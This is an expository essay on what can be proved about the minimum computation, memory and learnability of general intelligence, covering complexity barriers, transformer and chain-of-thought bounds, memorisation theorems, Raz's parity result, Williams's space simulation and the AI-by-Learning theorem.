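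Around 1990, researchers got past the relativization barrier and proved several surprising theorems by replacing logical formulas with polynomials, which can take many more values than true and false. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described a barrier for this technique, called algebrization, in which machines can also query the oracle for values of a corresponding polynomial. The known polynomial-based theorems remain true with this stronger oracle, but no argument that holds with it can settle whether P equals NP.

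This explains why decades of work have produced so little, but it doesn't imply that strong bounds are false or unprovable, and it doesn't exclude an n² bound for vision. The results of late 2026 have made some specialists more hopeful. Infobae reports that Or Zamir, one of the researchers who noticed the circuit bound in OpenAI's paper, told New Scientist that if the chance of ever resolving P versus NP had been one per cent the day before, it might now be five.

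### Bounds that depend on an assumption

The bounds so far do not depend on unproved assumptions, though some of their proofs have not yet been checked. Many hardness results that people cite about AI hold only if some unproved assumption is true. For example, if P differs from NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but this does not give a minimum number of operations for formulas of any given size.

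To get more definite rates of growth, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the steps needed for 3-SAT grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers have relied on it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed refutation. Chukhin and colleagues describe it as a method that takes 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps on formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which would make the hypothesis false. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof-checking system Lean verified a slightly weaker version of the result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and that the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are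 helping to organise an independent review.

If the refutation stands, the results that depend on the hypothesis lose their support, although some may still be true. P could still differ from NP, because the new method's running time grows far faster than any fixed power of n. Bounds proved by counting or gate elimination would also be unaffected, because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

The faster method would also give a new lower bound. Suppose every problem in some very large class had small circuits. A machine could then guess a small circuit that records the course of a long computation, and use a fast satisfiability method to check the guess. It would finish sooner than diagonalisation allows, so some problem in the class must need larger circuits. Chukhin and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound of about n√(log n) gates for a class that allows exponential time and an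 oracle for NP. They list a bound of n log n as still open for this class.

To derive a conditional bound on intelligence, one would also have to show that general intelligence requires solving arbitrary cases of an NP-hard problem, and there is no sign that people can do this.

### Bounds for restricted machines

Proofs become much easier when the machine has fewer ways of computing. Li and Yang's survey gives several examples. Circuits made only of AND and OR gates need exponentially many gates to detect whether a network contains a large group whose members are all connected to each other. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute the parity of n bits, even if each gate can read any number of inputs. An unrestricted circuit can compute it with n − 1 gates.

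OpenAI's matrix paper is about a different restricted machine, which must compute the exact product of two arbitrary n × n matrices by arithmetic. Infobae gives the claimed minimum as half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 this is 5 × 10⁸, while the school method takes 10¹² multiplications. At this size the bound is only five times the number of entries in the product (10⁸). Present AI systems spend most of their operations on multiplying matrices, but the theorem would limit only exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a system can use approximations or matrices that are mostly zeros. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims an exponent of 2, which would contradict OpenAI's claim.

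The transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, is the restricted machine that matters most for current AI. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can gather information from other positions. One pass therefore allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input, which makes it similar to a circuit with a fixed number of layers.

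What a pass cannot compute depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. With a fixed number of bits for each, one pass can compute no more than circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, so it provably cannot compute parity on long inputs. If the precision can grow slightly with the length of the input, the matching circuits also have threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. These circuits can compute parity and multiply, and almost nothing has been proved about their limits. In 2021, Li and Yang wrote that nobody could rule out that small circuits of this kind solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Most of the usual claims about what one pass of a realistic transformer cannot do therefore depend on unproved assumptions.

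One such claim concerns tracking a long series of changes, such as the order of five cards after thousands of swaps. *Ceiling of a Task*, a 2026 study, tested predictions about such problems. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. With the chain, the transformers were always right at every input length. When the researchers erased it, accuracy fell to chance. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to their baseline without it. These results agree with the theory, but they cannot prove a lower bound because they cover only the networks the researchers trained or tested.

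A chain of thought removes the limit on consecutive steps, because each new token can build on the earlier ones. If the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve every problem in P. How long the chain must be is an open question. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began the systematic study of minimum lengths in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises the known results. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within the circuit classes that limit a single pass. Under hard attention, where each attention head reads exactly one position at a time, parity, multiplication and finding the median all need a number of steps proportional to the input length. Deciding whether one point in a graph leads to another takes still more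 steps, roughly the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that allowing transformers even slightly more steps lets them solve problems they could not solve before. Real language models take weighted averages over many positions, so the bounds for hard attention do not strictly apply to them.

These results apply to an architecture, and the task itself may need far less computation. Suppose Llama 3 70B had to write one token for each bit to find the parity of a million bits. At roughly two operations per stored number, each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so the whole task takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A simple loop needs about a million operations and one bit of working memory besides a counter. The model could also write that loop as a program and run it. A lower bound on chains of thought would still be true,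 but it would not be a lower bound on the operations the whole system needs.

### Worst cases, large inputs and protein folding

A common objection is that these hardness results don't matter in practice. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* gives a general version of it. Hardness results usually concern exact methods that must work on every input, as the inputs grow without limit. A person or machine facing one particular problem can exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximation, or find a way to avoid solving it.

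Protein folding is a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid and has only two kinds of units. Yet many real proteins fold in well under a second, and in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes with nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

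Both facts can be true because the theorem is about finding the exact optimum for every possible sequence. Cells contain sequences that evolution selected partly because they fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known structures and also used the sequences of related proteins as clues. It did not have to find the best fold of an arbitrary chain, so the NP-hardness proof did not imply that AI would fail to predict the structures of natural proteins.

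The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a theorem can overturn a basic belief about how difficulty grows with input size without changing any practical case. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) traces the constants in the proof. The central step takes effect only when the number of variables and clauses together reaches about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶. When the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, the proof guarantees no gain over trying every possible assignment, for any formula that anyone could write down.

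The objection does not apply to everything in the field. The need to read the input gives an exact bound for each input size. The minimum of 18.5 million comparisons for sorting a million items holds on average over random orders as well as in the worst case. Modern cryptography also depends on problems that are hard for typical, randomly chosen keys. According to the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, even a superintelligence might be unable to break some codes, but this probably wouldn't limit it much, since it could get what it wanted without breaking them.

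A problem's hardness class is also some evidence of how difficult it is, though far from proof. Someone who knows only that one problem can be solved about as fast as sorting and that another is NP-hard should expect the second to take longer on large inputs, and will usually be right. Dean and Naibo (2024) defend a similar view of mathematical research in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, and they treat classifications of this kind as at least some guide to how hard it is to settle open questions in practice. They also argue that AI's mathematical successes up to then came from brute-force search and concerned statements that a single example could establish.

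The proofs of 2026 give reason to doubt the second part of their argument. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published computer-checked proofs of a conjecture from 1979, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic on polynomials. The conjecture is that certain polynomials have no small arithmetic circuits, which no single example could establish. Mathematicians have not yet publicly documented a full review. If the proofs are correct, finding proofs in general is still as hard as before, but the questions that mathematicians actually ask were easier for machines than that general difficulty suggested.

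Hardness results are better evidence about a task when its inputs are large and have little structure to exploit. They are weak evidence about the tasks that make up human intelligence, because people already perform those tasks with the resources of one brain.

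## What can be proved about memory

A proof about operations would not establish how many bits of memory intelligence needs, which is the other half of the 2010 question. Proving things about memory is in some ways easier, because the kind of counting that settles the sorting problem works well for it. A store of 10 bits has only 1,024 possible states, so no method can use it to tell 1,025 situations apart.

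### Simple predictors and the sequences that defeat them

The nearest thing to a lower bound on program length for general intelligence is a theorem about prediction. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, learns to predict any sequence of bits that a program can print. Could a short program that computers can run do nearly as well? In 2006, Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that none can. He used these definitions:

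- A predictor p is a program that reads any finite string of bits, always stops, and outputs a guess at the next bit.
- p learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again.
- K(ω) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the infinite sequence ω, and K(p) is that of p's behaviour, meaning the guesses it makes.

Legg proved that if a predictor p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on n or p. He allows the predictor unlimited time, working memory and data, so the bound applies only to program length.

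The proof is another case of diagonalisation, and builds a sequence that defeats p:

1. Run p to get its guess at the first bit, and write down the opposite. Run p on that bit to get its guess at the second, write down the opposite, and continue forever.
2. p is wrong about every bit of this sequence, so it never learns it.
3. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of p and a short routine that runs p and reverses its answer. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c.
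4. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So K(p) + c > n.

A predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is wrong about every bit of the sequence 101010..., which is about as simple as the predictor. Random guessing does not help, because a program can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit, keeping the predictor's success rate at about half.

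The bound is nearly the best possible, because Legg also describes a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Apart from a short routine, this predictor consists of a single number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all these programs side by side, waits until h of them have printed enough bits, and copies one that agrees with the sequence so far. Without h, it would have no rule for when to stop waiting. No algorithm can compute h for every n, and h contains nothing we would ordinarily call knowledge of the world.

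### Whether the theorem applies to people

People do not learn every simple sequence. A line of code that repeatedly multiplies a thirty-digit number by one constant, divides by another and keeps the remainder can print digits that nobody will ever learn to predict from the earlier ones. People therefore meet the theorem's condition only for small n, so the theorem implies an equally small minimum. It would imply a minimum near 100 terabytes, the lower of the thread's figures for the brain, only if people could learn every sequence that a program of 8 × 10¹⁴ bits can print.

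A stronger reason for doubt, from Legg's own paper, is that every sequence that only a long predictor can learn takes an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and takes its next guess from the first program whose output matches the bits seen. Any sequence that a computer could go on printing at a reasonable speed is in this class, so for practical purposes the lower bound on program length does not apply. But the predictor is extremely slow, needing about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess after 100 bits.

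Limiting the predictor's running time restores the lower bound in another form. For any fast predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by outputting the opposite of each prediction, which takes barely longer than making the predictions. But the program has to contain a working copy of the predictor, and nothing in a person's ordinary surroundings runs a copy of that person's brain and does the opposite of what it expects. The theorem limits predictors that must succeed on every sequence of a given complexity, and human intelligence doesn't guarantee such success.

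### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg's second result concerns statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For every n, infinitely many of these statements are true. He proved that for any consistent formal system that can express them, there is a number m such that the system cannot prove any of them when n is greater than m. For reasonable choices of system and programming language, he puts m at around 1,000.

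Suppose such proofs did exist for large n. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found one about some predictor p, and print p. This program contains the rules of the formal system, the search routine and the number n. The first two have a fixed length, and n takes about log n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. So p would have a description only slightly longer than log n bits, but by the first theorem p needs more than n − c bits. For large n these cannot both be true, so no such proof exists. The argument also assumes that the system proves no false statements about predictors, which is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.

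This result prevents anyone from proving an upper bound by showing that a particular design is good enough. It does not prevent proofs of lower bounds, and the first theorem is a lower bound with a short proof. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Language models came out of experiments, but his theorem does not explain why, because nobody requires them to learn every sequence of complexity 1,000.

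### Facts that no rule can supply

For people, a better source of lower bounds is knowledge that does not follow from anything else they know. Suppose a language pairs 30,000 words with 30,000 meanings, and the pairing is arbitrary. There are 30,000! (30,000 × 29,999 × ... × 1) possible pairings. A child who might be born into any of these languages needs at least log₂(30,000!) bits to retain the right one, which is about 403,000 bits or 50 kilobytes. This is a true lower bound on one part of human ability, but it is about two billion times smaller than 100 terabytes. A machine built for only one of these languages might need less, because that particular pairing could have a shorter description.

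The child in this example needs to store only what the task requires, but a learner with limited data may have to store much more. For example, a student might prepare for a quiz on 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to come up, by reading 1,000 randomly drawn questions with their answers. On average, 368 of the facts appear once, 264 appear more than once and 368 never appear. A student who remembers every answer they read and guesses the rest can expect to score 82 per cent. A student who remembers only the facts that appeared at least twice, perhaps hoping to find general patterns, can expect 63 per cent.

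Every fact in the quiz is worth remembering. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, dealt with the harder case where some examples are too rare to be worth storing and the learner cannot tell which. A bird species that appears once in 50,000 photographs might make up one photograph in 50,000 or one in ten million. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training with that example but probably would not have done so after training without it. In the simplest version of his model, the theorem is:

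expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

A one-off example is the only one of its kind in the training data, and τ is the expected frequency of such a kind. One of his cases has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs. With ten possible labels, the best learner has an error rate of about 15 per cent, and a learner that does not fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

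Feldman supports the model with results from private training, which guarantees that no single example has much effect on the finished system. On photographs of house numbers, a privately trained network reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 per cent without the guarantee. On handwritten digits, which presumably include fewer odd cases, the figures were 98 and 99.2 per cent. The larger loss on house numbers fits the theory, although private training also adds random noise, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

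Labels are short, so memorising them takes little space. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, showed that a learner may have to store nearly complete examples. In one of their tasks, each of many sources has its own random string of d bits. A training example names a source and shows the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. The test names a source, shows a beginning of some other length, and asks for the next bit. The learner cannot know in advance which bit the test will ask for, so it has to keep them all. For a source seen only once, a learner whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must store at least

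(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability q. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 430 bits, and the example itself has about 500 on average.

Much of what the learner stores can be useless. In a second task, meant to resemble image labelling, each kind of example has a few fixed bits and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so to be accurate it has to store a large share of both. Brown and colleagues prove that with n training examples of d bits each, every sufficiently accurate learner stores a number of bits proportional to n × d. They also trained ordinary classifiers on such data and, by querying them, recovered more than 97 per cent of the bits in the examples that were the only ones of their kind.

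This minimum depends on how much data the learner has. After many examples of each kind, the learner can tell which bits are fixed and discard the rest. With 1,000 kinds and examples of a million bits, n × d is 10⁹ bits, but with plenty of data about 330,000 bits, ignoring constants, are enough for an error rate within one percentage point of the best. A learner with little data can therefore need a much larger program for the same skill than a learner with a lot. People read and hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so the brain may need to store details that a machine with more data could discard.

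Brown and colleagues assume that the different kinds of example are independent. This is not true of language or images, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without the assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this work and concludes that some tasks with many yes-or-no features require memorisation when the learner has only one relevant example. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

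### How much a network can store

A language model's program consists mostly of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Several groups have measured how much information each parameter can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies. A program picks every attribute at random, so the amount of information is known exactly. Researchers increase the number of invented people until the network can store no more, then divide the bits it has learned by its number of parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same method and puts each person's attributes at about 47.6 bits.

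Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of compressed language models, summarises some of their other findings. The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit per parameter. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits made almost no difference, while reducing it to 4 bits lowered the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

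*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences instead of biographies, so there was no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount the networks stored rose and then levelled off, at about 3.5 bits per parameter for those trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore increased the amount stored by only about 9 per cent.

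These experiments show only how much data one training method managed to store. Morris and colleagues note that their figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may miss better settings of the parameters. In complexity theory, the same results are upper bounds on the network size required, because they show that a given number of parameters is enough to store a given amount of random data. The only upper limit on capacity that follows from counting is that a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits.

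Two papers also show how much the figure depends on the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter (a small set of extra parameters added to a trained model) and notes that the true capacity may be higher. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the biography experiment at five levels of precision, with more facts than the networks can hold. In some runs the stored knowledge collapsed, and the measured capacity then jumped up and down from one test to the next.

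If figures of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter also hold for much larger networks, Llama 3 70B could store about 18 to 32 gigabytes. This is within the 10 to 100 gigabytes that the LessWrong critic's bet implied for a human-equivalent mind, but it isn't evidence for the bet, because a network's capacity doesn't show how much memory a task requires.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, illustrate the difference. They trained small transformers to divide in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero on reaching a prime p. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and storing the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. Their networks stored about 0.785 bits of random data per parameter, so memorising the answers should take about 55,000 parameters. Yet slightly smaller networks got nearly every problem right, including problems outside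 the training set, so they had learned something more compact than the list of answers. The smallest program for this division is far shorter still, because a few lines of code are enough.

Unrelated facts can't be worked out from one another, so a model has to store each one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate the size of language models from what they know. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution opened. Specifying that year takes about 9 bits, even for someone who knows the rough period. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The size estimates have a 90 per cent range of about a factor of three in either direction. Li uses the facts a model knows to set a lower bound on its number of parameters, but this bound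 relies on measured storage capacities that a better training method might exceed.

Li's comparison over time is more useful for estimating minimum resources. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score on tests of reasoning and general ability halves about every three and a half months. If this were also true of facts, accuracy on his questions at a fixed model size should have risen by about 0.013 a month. The measured rise was 0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the program length of a general intelligence has two parts. The part for skills that follow rules has been shrinking, and nobody knows how short it can get. The part for facts has a minimum length that better design cannot remove, although a system that may consult a library can leave most of the facts there.

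Li also found that in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the model's knowledge better than the number used per token. A designer can increase what such a model knows without increasing the operations per token in proportion.

### Learning a hidden parity

Working memory also has simple lower bounds. If the judge in an hour-long typed conversation could end by asking the machine to repeat any earlier remark word for word, the machine would have to store all 36,000 bits the judge had typed. People cannot do this, so the bound does not apply to them. More surprisingly, learning something can need far more working memory than storing what was learned.

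The task is to find a hidden string of n bits. Each example consists of a random string of n bits and one extra bit. The extra bit is 1 if the hidden and random strings share a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden string is 1011 and the random string is 1101, they share a 1 in the first and fourth places. Two is even, so the extra bit is 0. The learner sees each example once and cannot go back to one it has not stored.

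The learner can find the n hidden bits in two obvious ways. The first is to treat each example as an equation about the hidden bits and solve the equations together. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough, but storing them takes about n² bits of memory. The second is to hold one candidate string in memory, test it on new examples until it fails, and then move on to the next. This needs little more than n bits of memory, but the learner may have to test up to about 2ⁿ candidates. For n = 1,000, the first method needs about a million bits of memory, and the second may have to test up to about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

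Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no method is much better. For any constant c below 1/20, there is a constant α > 0 such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) examples finds the hidden string with a probability of at most about 2^(−αn). With c = 1/25 and n = 1,000, the memory limit is 40,000 bits, forty times the length of the answer. The theorem shows that a learner with less memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, but it does not give the value of α, so it does not establish how many examples are needed at n = 1,000. Raz also notes that a careful version of the equation method needs only about n²/4 bits, or 250,000 in this case. The minimum memory for fast learning at this size is therefore between 40,000 and 250,000 bits, up to small corrections.

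The main step in the proof is counting memory states. Raz first considers learners whose memory records a set of equations that the hidden string must satisfy. He picks one memory state with about n/5 equations and estimates the probability that the learner reaches it. A random example contributes to exactly those equations with exponentially small probability, and this has to happen a number of times proportional to n, so the probability of reaching that state is about 2^(−an²) for some constant a. A memory of cn² bits has only 2^(cn²) states, so when c is small enough, the total probability of reaching any state with that many equations is still tiny. The harder part of the proof is showing that a learner of this kind can imitate any other learner closely enough.

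Raz explains why this bound is much stronger than the known results for ordinary computation. A program computing a function can normally reread its input at any time, and the space that holds the input does not count as memory. Under those rules, researchers have proved only that 3-SAT and similar problems require either nearly n bits of memory or slightly more than n steps. Raz's learner must use its own memory to store anything it will need to see again. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes an earlier proof that even a learner that can go through the examples twice needs a number of examples exponential in √n, unless it has memory of order n^1.5.

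The rule that each example arrives once is fairly realistic, but the task is not, since people without pencil and paper do not learn hidden parities of even a few dozen bits. The difficulty also seems to come from a special feature of parity that Brown and colleagues point out. The hidden string has to be learned all at once, because a partial set of equations usually leaves every bit undetermined. Words, faces and facts can be learned a few at a time. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) extends the method to more complicated formulas, but nobody has proved a similar bound for a task that people can do.

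### Long computations in little memory

A system that performs an enormous number of operations does not necessarily need a large working memory. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any yes-or-no problem that a multitape Turing machine can solve in t steps can also be solved by a method that uses only about √(t log t) bits of working memory. A multitape Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes, moving one cell at a time. The best earlier bound, from 1975, was about t/log t bits.

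A machine that runs for t = 10¹² steps could write on up to 10¹² cells, or 125 gigabytes at one bit each. Since log₂ t is about 40, the 1975 method needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3 gigabytes. The new method needs about √(t log₂ t) bits, which is 6.3 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes. These figures ignore constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, so the real requirement could be many times larger.

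The method divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends only on the results of a few earlier blocks, so the computation can be drawn as a tree, with the last block at the root and the blocks it depends on as branches. There are t/b blocks, so the tree has at most about t/b levels. Evaluating the tree directly means storing a result of about b bits at every level, which takes (t/b) × b = t bits and saves nothing. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to reuse the same b bits at every level. Their method turns the results into values of polynomials and combines them so that whatever was already in the memory cancels out. It needs only about log b more bits per level, to record its place in the tree. The total is about b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

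The method saves memory but takes much more time. It discards intermediate results and recomputes them whenever it needs them, and evaluating the polynomial for a single block takes a number of steps exponential in b. In the example, b is about 6.3 million. If the constant in the exponent were 1, one such evaluation would take 2^(6.3 million) steps, a number with about 1.9 million digits, compared with 10¹² steps for the entire original computation.

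Williams has not been able to extend the theorem to all programs for ordinary computers, which can access any memory location directly. It covers programs whose pattern of memory accesses is easy to compute in advance, as it normally is for one pass through a neural network. It also covers circuits, so one with s gates can be evaluated in about √s bits of working memory, times a power of log s. The theorem reduces only the space needed for intermediate results, not the length of the program, so the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B would still have to be stored.

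The theorem also implies that some problems that need only n bits of working memory take nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. If all such problems could be solved much faster, Williams's simulation would solve them with far fewer than n bits, which is impossible because programs with more working memory can provably solve more problems. One problem that takes nearly n² steps is deciding whether a given program will finish within a given amount of memory. Earlier bounds of this kind for general machines had reached only about n log n. Like the earlier bound from diagonalisation, this one is about predicting other programs, so it does not apply to what people do.

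Large savings in working memory are therefore possible in principle, but the increase in running time makes them useless when there is a deadline. Williams lists as an open question whether a method could save less memory in return for a much smaller increase in time. Until someone answers it, the number of operations a brain performs does not give a lower bound on the working memory a machine would need to do the same work.

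## Whether learning to be intelligent is provably hard

A system can take little computing to run even if finding it takes an enormous amount. For example, a small program can use a modern cipher and a secret 128-bit key to answer yes or no to any 128-bit question. It needs a few thousand operations per answer and a few kilobytes of storage. Someone who knows the cipher and has a list of questions and answers, but does not have the key, has no known way to copy the program that is much faster than trying the keys one by one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so at 10¹⁸ keys per second the search could take about ten trillion years.

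A compact program for general intelligence might be just as hard to find. In practice, this could limit software much as the 2010 commenter expected, because nobody can use a program that needs less computing power until someone finds it.

### Functions that nobody can learn from examples

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a fast method for learning every function with a small circuit would break widely used codes. The argument is simplest with the pseudorandom functions behind the natural-proofs barrier. The outputs of these functions look random to anyone without the key. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs.

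Suppose a fast learner could study some of these answers and then predict new ones correctly 60 per cent of the time. No learner can expect to predict more than half of new coin tosses correctly. Anyone given a list of answers from an unknown source could therefore run the learner on part of the list, check its predictions on the rest, and tell whether the answers came from a pseudorandom function or from coin tosses. By the definition of a pseudorandom function, nobody can do this quickly, so no such learner exists.

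The search takes too long, even though the learner has enough data and the program it must find is short and fast. Each yes-or-no answer rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 answers nearly always leave only the right one.

This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also concerns a class of functions, and does not show that any human ability is among the ones that nobody can learn. People cannot run a modern cipher in their heads. They do learn language, manners and arithmetic from one another, so at least one kind of learner can learn these from examples and instruction. A proof that human intelligence is hard to learn would have to show that the hardness applies to human behaviour.

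### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have made this connection. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries under ideal conditions to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Her data contain no errors, she can collect as many examples as she has time for, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a person exists. The algorithms she considers may all be fast to run, so any difficulty comes from the learning.

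They define her problem, AI-by-Learning, as follows. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D

- D is a distribution of pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it.
- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
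- B is the set of all possible behaviours, written as strings of a fixed length, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, but they must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This requirement is weak. With n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n², the AI only has to beat random guessing by one in a million, and the engineer's method may fail on most attempts.

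The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string x of n bits with a one-bit label y, and there is a size limit of k bits. The solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k bits gives the right label every time.
- In the chance case, no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.5, this is less than one in three billion above a half.

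The solver must decide which case it is. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is a half.
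3. Run M many times on new samples. If each run succeeds with a probability of only 1 per cent, 500 runs include at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time.
4. Test every program that M produces on further samples, and keep the best.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance". In the perfect case a good program exists, so M almost certainly finds one that beats chance. In the chance case no program within the size limit can do noticeably better than guessing.
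6. M would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If no such method exists, neither does M.

The conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, can solve an NP-hard problem. It also depends on the size limit, because in the chance case a program much longer than k bits might still predict the labels well, and step 5 would then give the wrong answer. So the theorem is about finding a program that fits in a given amount of storage, and an engineer with much more storage may have an easier problem.

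Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion seems to conflict with the success of current AI. They reply that engineers can only use methods that finish in a reasonable time, or stop slower ones early, and that neither approach solves the problem. They call the resulting systems "decoys", which look human-like in easy tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They allow that learning may be feasible when situations are very simple, but argue that the computation required becomes astronomical at the complexity of real life. In their view, impressive results come from lenient tests and convenient measures of success, and the systems keep falling short of human behaviour on stricter tests.

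They also deny that engineers could get around the theorem by learning one ability at a time. Quickly learning approximate models of the parts and quickly combining them would be a fast method for learning the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### The gap between the theorem and human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 2. The informal problem is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof runs M on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on that distribution. The appendix to the proof requires M to succeed on every distribution, and the proof can work under this definition. But the theorem is then about learning arbitrary functions, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily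 computed functions are hard to learn.

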